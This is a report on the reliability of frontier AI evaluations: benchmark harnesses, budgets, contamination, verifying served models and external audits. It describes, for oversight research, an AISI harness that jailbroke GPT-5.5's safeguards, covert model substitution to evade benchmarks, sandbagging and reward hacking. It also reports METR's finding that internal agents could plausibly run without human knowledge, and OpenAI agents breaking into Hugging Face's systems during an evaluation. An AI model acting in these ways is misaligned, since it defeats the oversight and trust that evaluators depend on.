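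| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
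| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline figures come from different reasoning effort levels, but the gap is about as large when the levels match. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every level, which fits OpenAI's explanation that a model without its earlier reasoning wastes effort redoing it.

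The 62.7 percent score is the one to use for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since they can all take the test through the same minimal interface. The 99.9 percent score shows how well Astra can play with the memory features OpenAI built for it. A customer who uses those features will get a result closer to 99.9 percent.

Many readers saw a comparison of scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the test with the Standard harness, and with that harness Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

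ARC Prize's testing policy bases each score on a single run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Readers cannot tell whether 99.9 percent is really better than 98.6, or whether the dip at low effort with the Standard harness is a real effect. The policy also sets a limit of $10,000 per run, which all twelve Astra runs exceeded. Unless ARC Prize applies the limit to every model or to none, some models could get a larger budget than others.

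### How the budget changes the result

Evaluators usually cap the total number of tokens a model can read and write during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models on attacks against a simulated computer network. OpenAI reports in its guidance on evaluations that raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of attack steps completed by up to 59 percent. Performance was still improving at the highest cap, so the test had not found the limit of what the models could do.

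In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in other fields. They gave six models much larger budgets than published evaluations typically allow and measured the average gain.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
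| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. SWE-Bench Pro's budget only doubled, while FrontierMath's grew tenfold. HealthBench scores, however, hardly changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 percentage points.

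Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A small budget can therefore understate the progress between generations. In AISI's own cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers raised the score by 25 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points without that feedback. Someone asking an expert question usually gets no such feedback, so the score with feedback overstates how useful the model would be to them.

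Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to keep the token budget low. AISI sets a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons in cybersecurity. Without the cap, the best models would solve so many of the available tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The cap and a simple harness keep the models comparable, but AISI acknowledges that the resulting estimates understate what the models can do.

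### Choosing a harness to fit the claim

A fixed harness makes scores comparable, but it can understate the capabilities of a model that relies on features the harness lacks. Tailoring the harness to the model improves its performance but also gives the developer a say in how evaluators measure its product. In guidance published in May 2026, OpenAI proposes choosing the harness according to the claim being tested.

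| Claim | Harness that OpenAI recommends | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build | Tools, budget and why the setup is realistic |
| One model is better than another | The same harness, or the same small set of harnesses, for both | Shared tasks, scoring, budget and known limitations |
| A model's safeguards can withstand attack | A setup built to carry out the strongest credible attack | The attacker's assumed resources, and the safeguards tested |

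The scheme is sensible, and it explains why neither Astra score is wrong. But OpenAI has an interest in it. The company wants evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding product, and it suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding models. Other companies' models might do worse in a tool that OpenAI designed. Stronger harnesses also produce higher capability scores, which suits a company that sells models.

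OpenAI's proposal is more convincing because it also recommends the strongest credible setup for tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer would prefer a low score. In one example it gives, AISI testers used Codex to build a harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The harness reused a successful bypass throughout a conversation and got the model to answer all the malicious cybersecurity requests that OpenAI had supplied. A test with simple prompts might not have shown how far an organised attacker could get.

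Regulators assessing whether a model is dangerous should therefore rely mainly on the higher score, since an attacker can turn on the same features. Even that score may be too low if performance was still improving when the budget ran out. The Standard score is better for tracking progress across models, but only while the harness stays the same. ARC Prize now plans to report both results and label them.

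Even with a fixed harness, testers cannot control everything. ARC Prize sends its puzzles to a model on the developer's servers, and it acknowledges in its paper that the model could be using tools there without the testers' knowledge. Testers also have to trust that customers will get the same model. Anthropic gave ARC Prize only a short time to test Claude Opus 5, so the foundation could run ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of effort (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

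### What a secret test prevents

A model that has seen a test's answers during training can score well from memory, a problem researchers call contamination. The usual protection is a held-out test set, which developers cannot see in advance. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games that show what the test is like, 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying moves that people had made, to show why those games make a poor test.

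Keeping the test puzzles secret stops models from memorising them, but developers can still train on imitations. A model can generate puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check its answers and learn from the results, millions of times over. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with earlier versions of its test, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. This suggests the model had seen such puzzles in training, but doesn't show how many or why. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones, so that practising on imitations of the public games would help less.

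Each test of a commercial model also exposes the private games, because ARC Prize has to send them to the developer's servers, so it calls this set "semi-private". The developers agree not to keep the data, and ARC Prize replaces the benchmark about once a year, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted everything. Evaluators can avoid the problem with downloadable models by running them on their own machines.

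ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and private games. People can study and train on the public games, so if the gap between the two sets shrinks, the private games may have leaked. This check requires knowing how difficult each set is. The April 2026 paper describes the public games as easier, whereas the testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's official results, 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the private ones, fit the paper's description better. But if the harder set varies by model, the gap is a poor sign of a leak.

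### Who owns the questions

Keeping the questions secret also helps less if the organisation being tested knows them. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take mathematicians hours or days to solve. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

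OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with the contributors, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But even without training on the problems, a developer can use its access to find out which topics come up, adjust its harness until the score improves, or choose the model version that scores best.

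Epoch AI held back the solutions to about 50 of the 300 original problems to check whether a model did worse on them. A holdout this small can reveal only a large advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25 percent, chance will typically move its score on 50 problems by about 6 points in either direction, and by 12 or more about one time in twenty. A comparison with the other 250 problems would reliably detect only a gap well over 13 points, so a developer that had gained 5 points from access to the other solutions would probably pass the check.

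The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The lower score does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because the company had tested an earlier version of the model with more inference compute and on a different selection of problems. But Epoch AI could not make its own measurement until OpenAI's 25 percent figure had been circulating for four months.

A safer arrangement is for the evaluator to own the questions and show developers none of them. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies too, but its policy gives them no special access to the private games. The policy also requires staff with a personal interest in a company to recuse themselves from decisions about testing it. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but only if ARC Prize follows them.

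### Choosing which results to publish

Developers can also gain an advantage by taking a fair test many times. Chatbot Arena, now run by the company LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess organisations rate players from their games.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model before publishing the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If Meta's 27 versions had the same true rating, and chance typically moved each measured rating by 10 points, the highest measured rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

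The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received less than a third combined. A company with more data can train its models to give the kind of answer Arena users prefer. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's success rate on a related test.

LMArena replied that the study contained factual errors, that its rules on private testing were public, and that any company could submit as many models as it liked. It also said that publishing scores for unreleased models made little sense because the public could not use them. Some of the researchers behind the study worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, so neither side was neutral.

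LMArena's reply reasonably answers the complaint that it favours certain companies, but it doesn't address the statistical problem. The best of 27 scores is likely to be too high even if every company may submit 27 models. LMArena could fix this by calculating the public rating only from votes cast after the company has chosen which version to release, because the luck that influenced the choice wouldn't affect those votes. It could also publish how many versions each company has tested.

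OpenAI also had to choose which of Astra's results to report. TNW reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent, which matches the run at maximum effort. OpenAI's launch post used the 99.9 percent from the run at high effort. The difference is small, and ARC Prize published all twelve results, so readers could see which one OpenAI had picked. They would not have that protection if a company had several unreleased models tested and then released only the best, because ARC Prize's policy promises publication within 30 days of a model's release but sets no deadline for models that are never released.

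### Errors in the test itself

Independent testers can follow every rule and still report a wrong score if the test contains mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Expert mathematicians had written and checked the originals. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to the website systems-analysis.ru.

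On that breakdown, 19 of the 50 hardest problems had errors. If every error had made the scoring program reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent. The real effect was probably smaller, since some errors may not have changed the answer. But the old and new scores are not directly comparable, and part of any rise between the two versions may come from the corrections.

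Public tests can be just as faulty. SWE-bench Verified automatically runs tests on a model's code to determine whether it has repaired the software. Some of these tests require details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so they reject repairs that work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models had often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had tests that could reject a correct solution.

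OpenAI had chosen tasks that were likely to have problems, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, 82 tasks are more than 16 percent of the full 500. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. A model that can reproduce the original repair can pass a test that would reject an equally good solution, so a very high score may be a sign of contamination. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, although it had released this version in 2024 after paying software developers to screen the tasks.

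OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. McFadyen and colleagues found that doubling the budget on this benchmark hardly improved scores. The models may have reached the limit of their ability, but faulty tests could also explain the result, since a larger budget is unlikely to help if the tests for the unsolved tasks reject correct fixes.

Anyone can check the SWE-bench audits because the tasks are public. With a secret test, outsiders have to rely on the owner to find and correct mistakes. Owners could reduce this problem by giving a few independent experts access to the questions, and by publishing old questions after replacing them. Publishing the old questions would let outsiders check past scores without giving developers the answers to the current test.

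## How can an outsider know which model was tested?

An evaluator usually reaches a closed model through an API, an interface that passes requests to the developer's servers and returns the replies. The evaluator sees a model name and the text of each reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that the text would not reveal. The provider could switch to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights (the model's parameters) less precisely, cut off part of a long conversation, shorten the model's reasoning, or reuse an old answer to a similar question.

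Most of these changes save money, but a provider could also use them to influence a test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of covert substitution, analyses attacks including benchmark evasion, in which a provider recognises test questions and sends them to a different model from the one its customers get. Doubts can arise without any dishonesty. For example, the public version of OpenAI's o3 was a different model from the one OpenAI used for its FrontierMath score. A test through the public API also doesn't measure the models that a developer's staff use internally.

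If the weights are public, an outsider can run a copy and compare its replies with the provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this with questions that look like ordinary use, so the provider has trouble recognising the test. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the many legitimate ways of running the same model. After a few hundred requests, it can detect that another model is producing 10 percent of the replies, and it stayed within its limit for false alarms on all 26 honest services in the trial. Neither method works for a closed model, because the outsider has no authentic copy to compare against.

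### Committing to a set of weights

A developer can commit to a specific model without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash of its weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single parameter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. If a developer publishes the hash before a test and later presents different weights as the tested ones, anyone who can compute the hash of those weights will see that it doesn't match.

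The commitment should also cover whatever else affects the replies. Song's design includes the number format, the hidden instructions that precede a user's request, and the rule for choosing each token. A safety filter that runs as a separate model would need its own commitment.

A hash shows that something has changed, but not how much. A trivial correction and a complete retraining both produce an unrelated hash, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the old test results still apply. A published hash also does not show which weights a server is running. Verifying that requires either trusted hardware or a mathematical proof.

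### Running the test in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and from its owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and holds a secret key for signing attestations, which are statements of what software and data the enclave ran. Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key.

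Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to run a test in which the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. It signs an attestation that ties the public key to that image.
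3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the model, and the auditor the test code and questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a restricted area, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the enclave's own software.
5. Only one overall result leaves the enclave, with an attestation that links it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The attestation goes into a public log.
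6. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads it, compares its hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the reply, the model and the test result.

The last step connects the test to the model in use. Without it, the log would show only that some set of weights once achieved the score.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The enclave had no access to a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models, and had so little memory that they had to compress the weights to 4-bit numbers.

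| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, compressed model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the four-core setup without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU, and adding the enclave roughly doubled the total cost. At 1.84 tokens per second, it would take about two months to generate 10 million tokens, a budget that researchers now use for hard mathematics problems. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs that support enclaves.

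The protocol also has a workaround for the memory limit. A developer can have an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the two versions, then use the compressed version's results to justify deploying the full model. But the statement proves only that the compressed model came from the full one, and the accuracy figures suggest that the two can perform quite differently.

Everyone involved must trust the company that makes the secure hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon, which also owned the computers. Researchers have broken into enclaves before, for example by making two memory addresses point to the same place. An attestation identifies the software image, so verifiers can reject versions with known flaws, but not versions with flaws nobody has reported. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds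 that current enclaves generally cannot handle the largest models, and that enclaves offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks. A developer who runs the enclave in its own building would have the best opportunity for such an attack.

The audit could run on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break all of it. But this gives thieves more targets, since breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak the model and the questions.

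*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that rival states could trust. It uses the sealed enclosure and separate processor that other researchers have considered for metering training compute. Anyone could inspect the design, and tampering would erase the secret signing key. The processor could test a model regularly during training and halt the run if a score passed an agreed limit. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but the paper describes a proposal with unsolved problems rather than a working device.

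### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince anyone that a computation gave a stated result while keeping some inputs secret, in this case the model's weights. It doesn't require trusting a chip maker.

Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. A verifier can pick a random list of numbers, r, and check whether:

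*A × (B × r) = C × r*

If each table has 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recalculate C in the usual way. A false C will almost certainly fail the check, because the developer had to commit to it before learning r. Full proof systems apply more elaborate random checks to every step of the model and hide the numbers used. They derive the random values by hashing the developer's commitments, so the developer can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

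According to Solberg (2026) in *Sable*, a system called zkLLM proved inference on models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes in 2024. The table compares zkLLM's results on a smaller model, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), with those of two systems from November 2026.

| System | Model | One proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
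|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One inference | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion active per token) | A request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 seconds |

FlashProve comes from Anthropic and several academic and industry partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The prover handles 24 requests at once and takes almost four minutes per batch, an average of nine seconds per request. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite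 comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The new proofs still need roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the text.

Each Sable proof reveals some values from the computation, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, for which a proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents.

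**Integer versions.** These proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic. Developers normally run models with rounded decimal numbers, and with those even the order of additions can change the result. The developer therefore has to build an integer version of the model, and the proofs apply to that version. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another.

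If 8 percent of tokens differ and the differences are independent, a 100-token reply has a 0.02 percent chance of matching throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the normal way matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. A developer would therefore have to serve the integer version to customers or accept a looser check, which would leave more room for tampering.

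**Coverage.** By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one generated token, the one to which the model gives the highest probability. An optional mode covers the whole reply but uses a looser standard. FlashProve cannot check replies whose tokens are chosen partly at random, as they are in most chatbots, and someone could cut a reply short without invalidating the proof. Its 1,024-token limit also rules out most of the long tests that matter for dangerous capabilities. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens and checks both the random choices and where the reply ends.

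The mathematics lets people check a proof without trusting the chip maker, but they still have to trust the software. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that the protocol works as intended. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, and the fast verifier gave the same result on every test proof. But Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the formal proof and the running code all describe the same system.

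**Spot checks.** Checking only a random sample of the computation takes much less work than checking all of it. If a provider tampers with half of the computation, each random check has an even chance of missing it, so ten checks catch the tampering 99.9 percent of the time. Song uses at least 105 checks, because a provider could keep generating proofs privately until the random sample missed the bad parts. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion.

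Song's method also works with the model as the provider normally runs it, with an allowance for rounding. But at the default setting it guarantees nothing if less than half the work is affected, so a provider could replace 49 percent of the tokens in every reply. Lowering the limit to 10 percent takes 691 checks. The method is at an early stage, and its main demonstration took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

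An evaluator allowed to hold the weights, as a government institute might be, can use the simpler method of rerunning a sample of logged requests and comparing the results. The same rounding differences make an exact match difficult, but a prototype presented at the AViD workshop deals with them.

### What an attested score establishes

In the Nitro prototype, Llama scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test. If a developer published an attestation of that score and the hardware was sound, outsiders would know that the developer hadn't swapped the model, changed the questions or edited the result. But Schnabl and colleagues cite a score of 66.7 percent for Llama on the same benchmark, from an uncompressed model with five worked examples in the prompt. The attested score would be authentic but would understate the model's ability by about 15 points. In a test for dangerous capabilities,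 a similar understatement could make a model look safer than it is.

The attestation also does not correct faulty questions or a poor harness, and it cannot show whether the developer trained the model to underperform. Petrie and colleagues call resistance to such training "a very difficult open problem". Their hardware might be able to verify that no such training took place, but doing so without exposing the developer's secrets would also be hard. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that verifying that a model scored below a treaty's limit does not show that the limit addresses the risk.

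Sealing the test can make some of these problems harder to find. METR's reviewers discovered reward hacking by reading what models had done, but the Nitro protocol releases only the final score. The auditor could put a program inside the enclave to look for cheating, but it would catch only the kinds its developers anticipated. For a demanding safety test, it would be better to let a few trusted reviewers see the full record and to use the attestation to confirm which model produced it.

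### Use on frontier models

The AViD summary says that current methods make it feasible to prove which model version is running, but that many verification techniques are not ready for large-scale use. Attestable Audits, Sable and FlashProve have all used open models. Anthropic released FlashProve as an unmaintained research project and has not announced plans to build it into its commercial services, according to Ticong.

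The closest reported case of use on frontier models is at Anthropic. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company said it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It said it had also begun signing all internal token traffic, which had already exposed one harmless fault. The company now calls the work "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it thinks methods less demanding than formal proof may be enough.

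Anthropic mainly wants the prototype to detect tampering by intruders or its own staff, so it can reasonably trust its own signing keys. An outside evaluator can't trust those keys, because a dishonest developer could use them to sign a false statement. For the prototype to serve as an external anchor, Anthropic would have to let evaluators check the outputs against a published commitment, with evidence that does not depend on the company's word. The same commitment would have to cover the model during testing, public use and internal use. Even then, a developer could run another model internally and produce no proofs for it. Only a check on how the developer uses its computing power could expose this.

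## Who audits the developers, with what access and whose money?

To learn about models that a developer uses only internally, someone has to enter the company and examine its records, its hardware and how its staff make decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of examination an audit and concludes that no established practice of it existed as of December 2025.

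Most outside assessment is narrower. Some evaluators test what one model can do, as METR does when it estimates a time horizon. Others check whether the evidence supports a developer's written claim. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI tried to make its open model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible to learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to review its methods and results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it adopted some of their recommendations and explained why it had rejected the others.

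An audit covers the whole organisation, including security against theft, unreleased models and the process for approving a release. Brundage and colleagues argue that a narrower audit risks "abstraction errors", in which an assessor mistakes a part for the whole. A company might loosen a safety filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might carry them out when other software breaks the work into small steps. And if thieves can copy the weights from a research server, they can run the model without filters, however well protected the public service is.

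### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The levels describe an auditor's access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's replies, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each token. White-box access gives the auditor everything, including the weights.

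| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit can detect | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Glaring problems in one system | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; compute records; interviews across departments | More mistakes, including in company practices, but probably not fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
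| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Any significant deception | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, examines the model's internals for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and checks statistically whether the audited model is the one customers use. The higher levels also require a full account of the company's computing power, since any that is unaccounted for could point to a hidden training run.

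Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments starting soon. Many of the contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and companies often changed their systems without inviting the evaluators back. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

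### Access under the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. It says this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but defines none of these. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests a definition for each.

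| Access level | Model access | Information about the model | Term in the code | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Significant gains in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

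The mapping is an interpretation that doesn't bind the European Commission, but it would give evaluators something definite to ask for. Deeper access can reveal a danger that sampling misses. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who collects 100 replies will miss it about 90 percent of the time. A tester with the token probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

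Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deception by AI models, and Britain's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That leaves little time to find a fault in a test, fix it and run the test again.

Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works with several developers could carry ideas between them. Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its public model accounts and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms.

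### Who has been let in

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test leading models before release, but they depend on the companies' consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Governments can still apply pressure. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim) describes how the White House told OpenAI in June to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 while officials approved customers one at a time.

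METR has had the widest access of any private evaluator. For a report published in May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). In separate three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, testers tried to get past the systems that monitor internal agents and found new weaknesses at both companies.

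In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. The inquiry gave the public an outside account of the attack, but six days is far less than the months AAL-2 calls for.

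On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to using independent external auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that the accord leaves funding, access and reporting unsettled.

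Both companies have since announced arrangements, Anthropic on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November.

| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with company hardware, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
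| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope |
| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture | Model evaluations, attacks on safeguards and checks on behaviour | Still at an early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months with selected models; OpenAI chooses which staff may speak |
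| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring during the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a research non-profit | Gaps in the company's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Unwanted behaviour that develops during training | "Deep access", not defined further |

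METR's position at Anthropic seems close to AAL-2. It falls short of AAL-3 because some areas are closed to METR. Its six staff have more freedom than any outsider at OpenAI. OpenAI's programme has elements of AAL-2, such as access to source code and training data, but each evaluator sees only part of the company.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,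 welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. That criticism is fair, since the terms give outsiders less access than an employee has.

### Duties in law

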